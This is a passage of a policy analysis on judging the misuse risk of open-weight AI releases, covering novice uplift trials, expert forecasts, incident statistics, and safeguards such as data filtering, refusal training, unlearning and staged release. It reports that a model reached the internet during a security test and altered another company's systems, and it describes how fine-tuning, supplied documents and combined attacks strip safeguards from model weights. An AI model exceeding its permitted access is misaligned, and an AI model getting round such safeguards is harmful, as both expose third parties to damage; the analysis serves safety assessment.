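AI helped novices much more with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the study's headline claim that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Average accuracy with AI was about 3.5 times what it was without.

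Zhang and colleagues had few participants. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, and 47 others with programming experience did the coding tasks. The effect was still large enough to show clearly, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people could gain more from the same models as they learn to use them better. About 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

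Reflection AI ran a small trial before releasing Beam. It gave ten novices Beam and another ten Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users 6.6, but a single Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because no group worked without AI and ten people per group are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

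Another weakness of the comparison with Kimi K3 is that Beam's users may have done worse because Beam refused more requests. The two models scored almost the same on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, where Beam answered 61% of questions correctly, the highest score of 13 open models, and Kimi K3 answered 60%. On another test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If refusals explain why Beam's users did worse, Beam's safety advantage would disappear as soon as someone fine-tuned it to stop refusing. An applicant should therefore run its trial on a copy altered in this way.

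There is much less evidence about how much AI helps human hackers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) studied a novice who entered hacking competitions with the help of AI agents, and found that the agents made it easier to start by providing an overview, structure and guidance. Because it is a case study, it cannot show how much better a novice does with AI than with ordinary tools. A controlled trial should be easier to run for hacking than for biology, because people can safely attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. An assessor could give half the participants an altered model and count the steps each group completes, just as AISI counts the steps models complete on their own.

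Timing is a problem for any trial that informs a release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a separate programme of trials, ideally one every six months, because long studies don't fit commercial release schedules. An authority could sponsor such a programme using the best open models, and each applicant could then use ordinary tests to compare its model with them. GovAI also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

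### What forecasters expect

No trial can cover the whole path to an epidemic, so assessors also rely on expert forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They were asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

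In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, or 0.4% with three countermeasures: safeguards against tricking models into complying with harmful requests, mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, and a requirement that developers keep the weights of their most advanced models closed. The developer of an open model can't cite the 0.4% figure in its favour, because publishing the weights weakens the first countermeasure and removes the third.

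Experts also predicted the results of the laboratory trial poorly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

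After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Taken literally, the first survey implied a risk of 1.5% once o3 had matched the virologists. Yet the second panel, questioned months after that happened, started from 0.3%. Although the panels and their exact definitions of an outbreak differed, an assessor should hesitate to use a conditional forecast to convert a benchmark score into a risk.

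Forecasts conditional on a trial result may be more useful. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded. A fivefold increase in laboratory success thus slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, presumably because the forecasters thought other barriers would still stop most attackers.

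For cybercrime, forecasters can start from recorded losses, such as the nearly $21 billion the FBI recorded from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference reflects progress in all models, open and closed, so an assessor could attribute only part of it to any single release.

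### Records of real misuse

A count of crimes committed with open models would be the most direct evidence. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite the discovery of open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) gives the example of Xanthorox, an AI model for offensive hacking that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and runs on private infrastructure.

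These cases show that misuse occurs, but not how often it does. Investigators can find abuse images because the images circulate, but they can seldom tell from a fraudulent email which model helped write it. De Gregorio explains that users of open weights can disable watermarks, the hidden signals that identify a model's output, and that their activity is not recorded. Providers of closed models can search their logs for abuse and publish what they find. The known cases could therefore involve mostly closed models even if criminals preferred open ones.

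A lack of incident reports proves little unless someone can estimate what share of incidents would come to light. Suppose investigators trace 2% of the incidents to which a model contributes. If there were 50 such incidents, they would trace one on average and have a 36% chance of tracing none. An empty incident log is even weaker evidence when the developer cannot see its users, because incidents may have occurred without anyone writing to the company.

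An authority could learn more by sampling. For example, it could take a random selection of cybercrime cases and ask police forces to record whether they found an AI model on the suspect's computers, and which one. The sample would miss criminals who escape arrest, but the authority would at least know how many cases the police had checked.

### What a record without incidents can show

Even a complete record with no incidents is compatible with a real risk. If each independent trial has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a large n gives the rule of three:

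**95% upper bound ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without an incident therefore rule out a rate above about 3%, and a thousand rule out one above 0.3%. For very small samples, the rule slightly overstates the bound. If none of ten participants completes a dangerous task, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

In the hospital example, there are 200 attempts a year, with success rates of 0.10% without the release and 0.15% with it. A year without an incident gives an upper bound on the success rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is ten times the higher rate. Such a year has an 82% chance of occurring without the release and a 74% chance with it, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the release was safe. An authority would need roughly 140 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase and no more than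 a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. Repeated attempts at one task are often not independent, and ten volunteers working for five hours each do not closely resemble a determined group with a year to work.

### Combining the evidence into a range

An applicant should file a range of added incidents instead of a single figure because the evidence for each step is so uncertain. The table shows such a range for a hypothetical release in the hospital example, with the number of attempts held at 200 a year.

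| Step | Low | Central | High | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that use the new model | 10% | 25% | 50% | Expert forecasts |
| Present chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.50% | Incident records |
| Relative rise in that chance with the model | 10% | 50% | 200% | Uplift trial |
| Share of the rise that remains after defenders respond | 50% | 75% | 100% | Expert forecasts |
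| **Added incidents per year** | **0.0002** | **0.02** | **1** | All rows multiplied by 200 attempts |

The central estimate is one added incident in about 50 years, but the full range extends to one a year. That range is too wide, because its ends require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. The applicant can get a more realistic range by simulation, as Righetti did. A computer draws a random value for each row, multiplies the values together, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 90% of the results. If each row gives a 90% range, the errors are independent, and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is about 0.001 to 0.15 incidents a year.

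Suppose the authority's limit is one added incident in eight years, or 0.125 a year. The release would fail because the upper end of its estimated range is 0.15. Most of the spread comes from the present success rate and the relative rise, so the applicant would gain most by studying those. If a larger uplift trial narrowed the relative rise to between 30% and 80%, the upper end would fall to about 0.10 and the release would pass.

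However, the errors may not be independent. A model that is easy to use could attract more attackers and also help each of them more, which would push the upper end back up. The applicant should state what it assumed and show how the result changes without that assumption. Where two kinds of evidence conflict, such as a trial that found no effect and forecasters who expect one, the applicant should run the calculation once with each, because averaging them would hide the disagreement from the people deciding.

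### Proof of harm or evidence of safety

With ranges this wide, the decision often depends on how the authority treats missing evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that language models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed. It also found no detailed model or empirical analysis of how better access to information raises the risk across all the steps of an attack. Someone who wants proof of harm before restricting a release can cite these findings to argue that the danger is still speculative, while the benefits of open models are real. De Gregorio, who takes the hacking risk seriously, also thinks restrictions should be exceptional and target specific dangerous capabilities.

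Zhang and colleagues take the opposite position. They want governments and developers to show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or to put much stronger safeguards in place before releasing the models widely. Their argument is stronger for open weights than for closed models, because an authority can end a delay, however much it hurts users, but cannot undo an open-weight release.

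Demands for proof of harm or proof of safety are unworkable when taken to extremes. Proof of harm would come only after people had downloaded the weights, and for rare attacks it might take more than a century. Proving safety, in the sense of showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 would-be attackers succeed, would require about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. An authority that insisted on this would in effect ban open releases.

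A more workable rule would judge a study by whether it could have detected the effect that matters. Suppose the authority decides that a doubling of novices' odds of success would be unacceptable. It could then require a trial with at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. At the success rates Hong and colleagues saw, such a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. A null result from a trial of that size would be real evidence for the applicant, while one from 20 people would count for very little.

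The authority could also vary the rule with the severity of the harm, within the burden of proof the law sets. For an attack that could kill thousands, it could treat a missing or uninformative study as a reason to refuse release. For spam or petty fraud, where society can absorb a mistake and respond, it could allow release unless there is evidence of a material increase in harm. GovAI advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which for an open-weight model means before publication.

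## Safeguards built into the weights

An open-weight developer has to finish its safeguards before publication, and users can discard any that are not part of the weights. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model (unlearning), or train the model to resist later alteration. Filtering has lasted longest under attack in published experiments. But those experiments used small models, which could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. The evidence from models near the frontier is much weaker.

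### Refusal training

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it when it declines. This changes how the model responds but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calls such suppression fragile in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, and says it could plausibly work only when people use the model through services that the developer monitors. OpenAI's researchers easily removed gpt-oss's refusals, which supports this view.

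Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when it has no harmful purpose, according to earlier research cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026). A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters might therefore unknowingly make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Refusal training hinders legitimate users. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask a question in the same words, and a cautious model refuses both. With open weights, either of them can remove the refusals, so refusals mainly stop people who use the model unmodified.

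### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, the developer trains a model that has already learned something dangerous to fail questions about that subject while still answering others. One version, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal calculations whenever they begin to represent that subject. It works well on ordinary test questions. In some of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology better than filtering did, with similarly small effects on general ability.

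But the knowledge seems to remain in the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden biology, and the models soon began answering the forbidden questions again. The articles are unlikely to have taught them the subject, so the models had probably retained the knowledge. Casper and colleagues draw the same lesson from a wider body of research, which shows that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

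Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare the model for such attacks. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. A real attacker, however, can use a method the developer did not simulate. Two later evaluations of a prominent technique of this kind found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged abilities it was meant to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly for these reasons and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

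Other studies have found no better results. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine studies to support their conclusion that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples, and several hundred steps take very little work.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

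O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 1/440 of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The models had the same design and amount of training, and differed only in whether their data had been filtered.

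The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for words on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checks and went straight into the training data. Second, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain dangerous material. A leaflet on covering coughs could therefore stay in the training data even if it mentioned pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

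The researchers tried a strong and a weak filter, both of which erred towards removing too much. The strong filter removed everything the blocklist had flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the higher-quality data for the final phase. The weak filter did the same to the main data but used the classifier on the final-phase data, and removed only 5.0% of it.

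O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, and the researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%. In one version of the test, the models didn't see the options, and the researchers checked which answer each model rated most likely. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

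Filtering did not lower scores on general tests of knowledge, language and common sense, but those tests measure abilities unrelated to biology. A filter that discards every document with a few suspicious words is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of the biology it was not meant to remove, which a vaccine laboratory would care more about.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. By their count, the fine-tuning was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But it used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not very much in absolute terms.

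The table compares filtering with circuit breaking under six kinds of attack.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 16 example questions and answers | Helped, but less than circuit breaking | Held up better |
| Prompt optimised by computer | Held up better on average | Held up less well |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No effect on the safeguard | Failed quickly |
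| Fine-tuning on the missing biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Passage containing the answer | Failed | Held when added to a filtered model |
| Fine-tuning and the passage together | Failed | Failed, even when added to a filtered model |

The fifth row shows the main weakness of filtering. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because a model can understand a passage on a subject it wasn't trained on. Many AI systems now search the web and collect such passages themselves. Adding circuit breaking fixed this weakness, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

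Some descriptions of the study overstated its results. The models' scores rose with fine-tuning, and the models could use dangerous information that was given to them, but Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

By autumn 2026 the paper's lead author had become more critical of it, worrying on the LessWrong forum that it had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution (O'Brien, 2026). The paper had played down attacks that use a search tool, on the grounds that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model. O'Brien now thinks that argument relied too much on the chatbots of 2025. AI agents can save even an expert a great deal of work, as O'Brien, who can program, found when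 using them to run experiments. They may do the same for an attacker who already has the right papers but lacks the time or skill to use them.

### Results near the frontier

The evidence from larger models is mixed. O'Brien reports that Anthropic reached the same broad conclusion as *Deep Ignorance* in its own filtering experiment, using different methods. Casper and colleagues, however, cite OpenAI's finding that the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on details of the filter, but they can't compare the efforts precisely because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

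The most prominent recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion weights, over 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Before the open release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

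Moonshot then took versions of the model trained with and without the removal and tested them on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the model. Constantin also gives scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
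|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

At face value, removing the data cancelled about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3, and even that may overstate the effect. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that size, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. With 42 tasks the difference would be four, which could also be chance. The improvement on K3 is far too large to dismiss as chance.

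Moonshot also filtered later in the process than O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training. The result shows that filtering the later stages left a very capable model, but not that filtering from the beginning would fail at this scale.

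The comparison also measures the model only as released, so it does not show how much fine-tuning would be needed to recover the lost points. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights have been on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since early November, so outsiders can now test this.

Moonshot defends the release mostly by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. The company says it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's score gives some support to this argument about marginal risk, but the argument provides little evidence about the safeguard. Baptista (2026) reported the change for Reuters in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, and O'Brien objected that readers of the headline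 would not learn how weak the results were. Still, few other developers have published a comparison like Moonshot's, and Maier suggests asking them to do so.

O'Brien thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien also thinks the science needed to do this is missing, and that scaling up known techniques will not be enough. An authority should therefore assume for now that a capable attacker can defeat any safeguard in a frontier model's weights, unless the applicant has strong evidence to the contrary.

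### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data works best when a danger depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, for example, needs particular findings and laboratory methods. Few texts outside biology contain this information, so a developer can filter it out without removing much history, law or arithmetic.

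Hacking ability overlaps much more with useful skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program behaves, write more code and keep trying when something fails, as every good programming assistant does. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security among the open problems of data filtering. OpenAI's experiment also suggests that the two are hard to separate, since many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from poor use of time and tools. Training the model to be a better programmer will correct those weaknesses, even if the developer removes every hacking manual from the data.

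An attacker also usually gives the model much of the information it needs for a hack. The flaw is in the target's code, which the model can examine during the attack, as it did in Moonshot's test. Filtering is weakest when the model is given the information it lacks.

Removing all security material would also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. A model that could not recognise flaws would be of little use to these teams and might write more flawed code.

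Even in biology, the developer has to decide how much to remove. Casper and colleagues find that filtering an entire field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering a niche topic within it, probably because a model can work out some of what is missing from related material. A reader of O'Brien's posts raised this objection to *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that a model with enough physics and chemistry could reconstruct how to build a bomb without having read about one. Models with 6.9 billion weights may be too weak to do this, but stronger ones may not be. If so, developers will have to filter more as their models improve, which will remove more useful knowledge.

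Filtering training data helps least with harms that require no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which were trained with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that filtering can limit a model's knowledge but not its tendencies. A model can write a fraudulent email or a threat without training on rare documents, so an applicant cannot expect filtering to help much with fraud and harassment.

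### What an assessor should ask for

An applicant should state a safeguard's durability as the data, computing, skill and money needed to defeat it and bring the model up to the level the authority considers dangerous. The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor substitute because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that collecting suitable material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result.

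Suppose testers bring a filtered model up to the dangerous level with $30,000 of specialist data, $1,000 of computing and two months' work by an engineer paid $15,000 a month. The total of $61,000 would deter most criminals. But if one group pays it and publishes the altered model, and 1,000 people download it, the cost averages $61 per person. The assessor should therefore ask whether a typical criminal could afford $61,000, and also whether anyone would have a reason to spend it and share the result.

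The figure should also reflect the cheapest attack that works. A filter may withstand $61,000 of fine-tuning but fail when someone pastes the right paper into the prompt, in which case its durability is limited by how hard that paper is to find.

People who did not build the safeguard should test it. Developers tend to try the attacks they have prepared for, and outside evaluators have already overturned encouraging early results for tamper-resistant training. O'Brien's reassessment of *Deep Ignorance* shows that good intentions are not enough. The paper describes several kinds of attack on its own models and reports the failures, yet O'Brien now thinks it should have concentrated on how to break the safeguard. An authority could pay outside testers a bonus for defeating the safeguard, so that they have as much reason to succeed as an attacker would.

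Those testers need to try several kinds of alteration, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning, supplied documents and combinations of these. *Deep Ignorance* would have made filtering look much stronger if it had left out the combined attack. Testers should also vary the form of the test. One attack interfered with the filtered models' internal calculations and raised their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at picking out likely answers without knowing more biology. An assessor who used only the multiple-choice test might have concluded that the filter had failed.

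The applicant also has to show how much the safeguard reduces the model's useful abilities. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two models that differ only in the safeguard, as *Deep Ignorance* does. A frontier developer can hardly train its largest model twice, but it could train a smaller pair, or compare two versions of a late training stage as Moonshot did. The tests should include the fields closest to the dangerous material, such as medical genetics for a biology filter and code review for a hacking filter, because a general average can hide a large loss in one of them. They should also cover several languages, because an English blocklist will miss a paper in Chinese. Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages among the unsolved problems.

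Filtering has to happen before or during training, which makes it awkward for a certificate that a developer seeks at the end. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may not discover a faulty filter until after a long training run, and that fixing it could mean retraining from scratch. A company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will resist retraining it, and a regulator may be reluctant to require it. If an authority intends to give credit for filtering, it should publish the list of subjects early enough for developers to filter them before training.

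## Judging whether measures against misuse are reasonable

If a capable attacker can defeat any safeguard in a frontier model's weights, the criterion on misuse depends heavily on the developer's other measures. The developer can try the model out on its own servers first, warn likely targets, publish a weaker version or restrict use through the licence. Some of these measures still help after others have copied the weights, but few stop a determined attacker. An assessor therefore needs a standard for how much effort is enough, and can borrow one from negligence law or industrial safety.

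### Staged release and early access

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company, which publishes the open model Inkling, would release a more dangerous model. First, a small group would use the model on the company's servers. The public would then use it there under monitoring. Next, users could fine-tune the model while the company still held the weights. The company would not automatically publish the weights, but as of July 2026 it had not decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

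A closed stage can reveal problems before a developer publishes a model's weights, as it did for Meta. Meta opened its Muse Spark 1.1 model to paying users on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, according to Tech Policy Press, it disclosed that a contractor's mistake had let the model reach the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. Meta could still have restricted the model at that point. It published weights for a version of Muse Spark on 15 October.

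A monitored stage catches only people who use the model during it. An attacker who knows that the weights are due in three weeks has good reason to wait. Developers can still learn something from less patient users. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial stage will typically leave the training data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse.

They also discuss technical compromises between closed and open release, but none is ready for large models. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and constant traffic with the servers slows the model. The developer could instead publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights.

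Early access for defenders has a more lasting effect. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations its closed model Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use it. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. A hospital that installs a patch for one of these flaws is protected from any copy of any model that might exploit it. But an open developer can give defenders a head start only until it publishes the weights, whereas Anthropic could extend theirs for as long as they needed. Early access also does much less against fraud, which often relies on deceiving people rather than on flaws that software patches can fix.

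Another option is to give the weights only to vetted recipients, which Petropoulos and colleagues foresee for some future models. Each recipient would hold a complete copy, so a single leak could have the same effect as an open release. Vetting is difficult even for a hosted service. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department required a licence in June 2026 for any foreign person's access to two closed Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, which a developer cannot do after releasing a model's weights openly.

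### Publishing a less capable model

A developer can also keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta did this in October, when it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. This measure still works after the weights are published, although fine-tuning may add some of the missing abilities.

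However, "weaker" is relative, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows that the published model was strong by the standards of other open models. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be open, and found that it met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, too late to affect the decision to release them.

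### Licences, hosts, marks and reports

Licence terms work best against companies with assets to lose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. Statistical tests can now indicate whether two models were trained independently, which would help a developer prove that somebody had breached its licence. But the developer must first find the copy, then find a court with jurisdiction over whoever is using it.

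Websites that host models and companies that rent out computing power can restrict access after publication. Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban on a dangerous open model could apply to Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would make the model as unattractive to ordinary businesses as other illicit goods. It concedes that foreign services are largely out of reach. Even in America, hosting sites struggle to find models that break their existing rules, as Casper and colleagues note. Cloud companies also cannot restrict models that run on private machines, and Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers despite having 816 billion weights.

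California now requires some of these measures by law. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California must, as far as technically feasible, embed hidden marks of origin in the images, video and audio it makes. The marks, which are not required for text, must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

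For open weights, those requirements conflict. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that common modifications, such as compressing or fine-tuning a model, can make its marks undetectable. If the courts interpret "technically feasible" leniently, open developers will have to do little, but under a strict interpretation some may be unable to comply.

SB 1000 also divides duties between developers and the people who license their models. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. The developer has no duty to monitor licensees, so it may never learn what people have done with a model that anyone can download.

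A reporting channel can help the developer find faults it would otherwise miss. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) describes the practice at Drupal, the open-source website software he founded. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. An open-weight developer could do the same. This would protect honest users, who have good reason to install a corrected model, but would do little to stop deliberate misuse of existing copies.

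### The Hand formula

SB 53 does not specify how many of these measures a developer must take. ARI, an advocacy group, points out that a company could comply while announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed went further and required reasonable safeguards, but a regulator would still need a way to decide what is reasonable.

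American negligence law offers one in a judgment about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A precaution is due when

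**B < P × L**

The judge held that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless there was an excuse.

When the formula is applied to a safeguard, P should be the amount by which the safeguard reduces the probability of the loss. Otherwise a useless safeguard would get credit for preventing the whole loss. In the hospital example, the release adds 0.1 serious incidents a year. Suppose each incident costs $50 million and better models make the released model irrelevant after two years. The release then adds 0.2 incidents in total, or $10 million of expected harm. The table compares three possible precautions, with invented costs and effects.

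| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Cost divided by harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for hospital security teams, which prevents 30% of the added incidents | $1.2 million | $3 million | 0.4 |
| Prizes for outsiders who find dangerous faults, which prevent 5% | $0.9 million | $0.5 million | 1.8 |
| A built-in safeguard that attackers need one month of the 24 to remove | $4 million | $0.42 million | 9.6 |

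Under the Hand formula, only early access is required. The built-in safeguard fails the test mainly because it does not last. If it held for the full two years, it would prevent $10 million of harm and easily justify its cost.

These answers depend on estimates that may be uncertain. If the release could add anywhere between 0.02 and 0.5 incidents a year, early access would prevent between $0.6 million and $15 million of harm, and at the low end it would no longer be worth $1.2 million. An authority could decide in advance which part of the range to use, and choose the upper end for the most serious harms.

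### Custom, best technique and reasonable practicability

An assessor could instead compare the developer with its competitors. In the classic case on this approach, summarised in Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*, two tugs were each towing three coal barges when a storm sank the last barge in each tow. A radio forecast would have warned the captains, but their own radios were broken and their employer, as was normal at the time, had not supplied any. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) treated common practice as usually, but not always, good evidence of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does.

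An assessor who relied on industry custom in 2025 would have required very little of open-weight developers. Casper and colleagues checked the documents for the most downloaded model families of that year, one from each of ten organisations. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, some in no more than three sentences. One reported testing an altered model, and none mentioned staged release, tamper-resistant training or ways of tracing copies. Developers may have done more than they documented, and several have used staged releases since.

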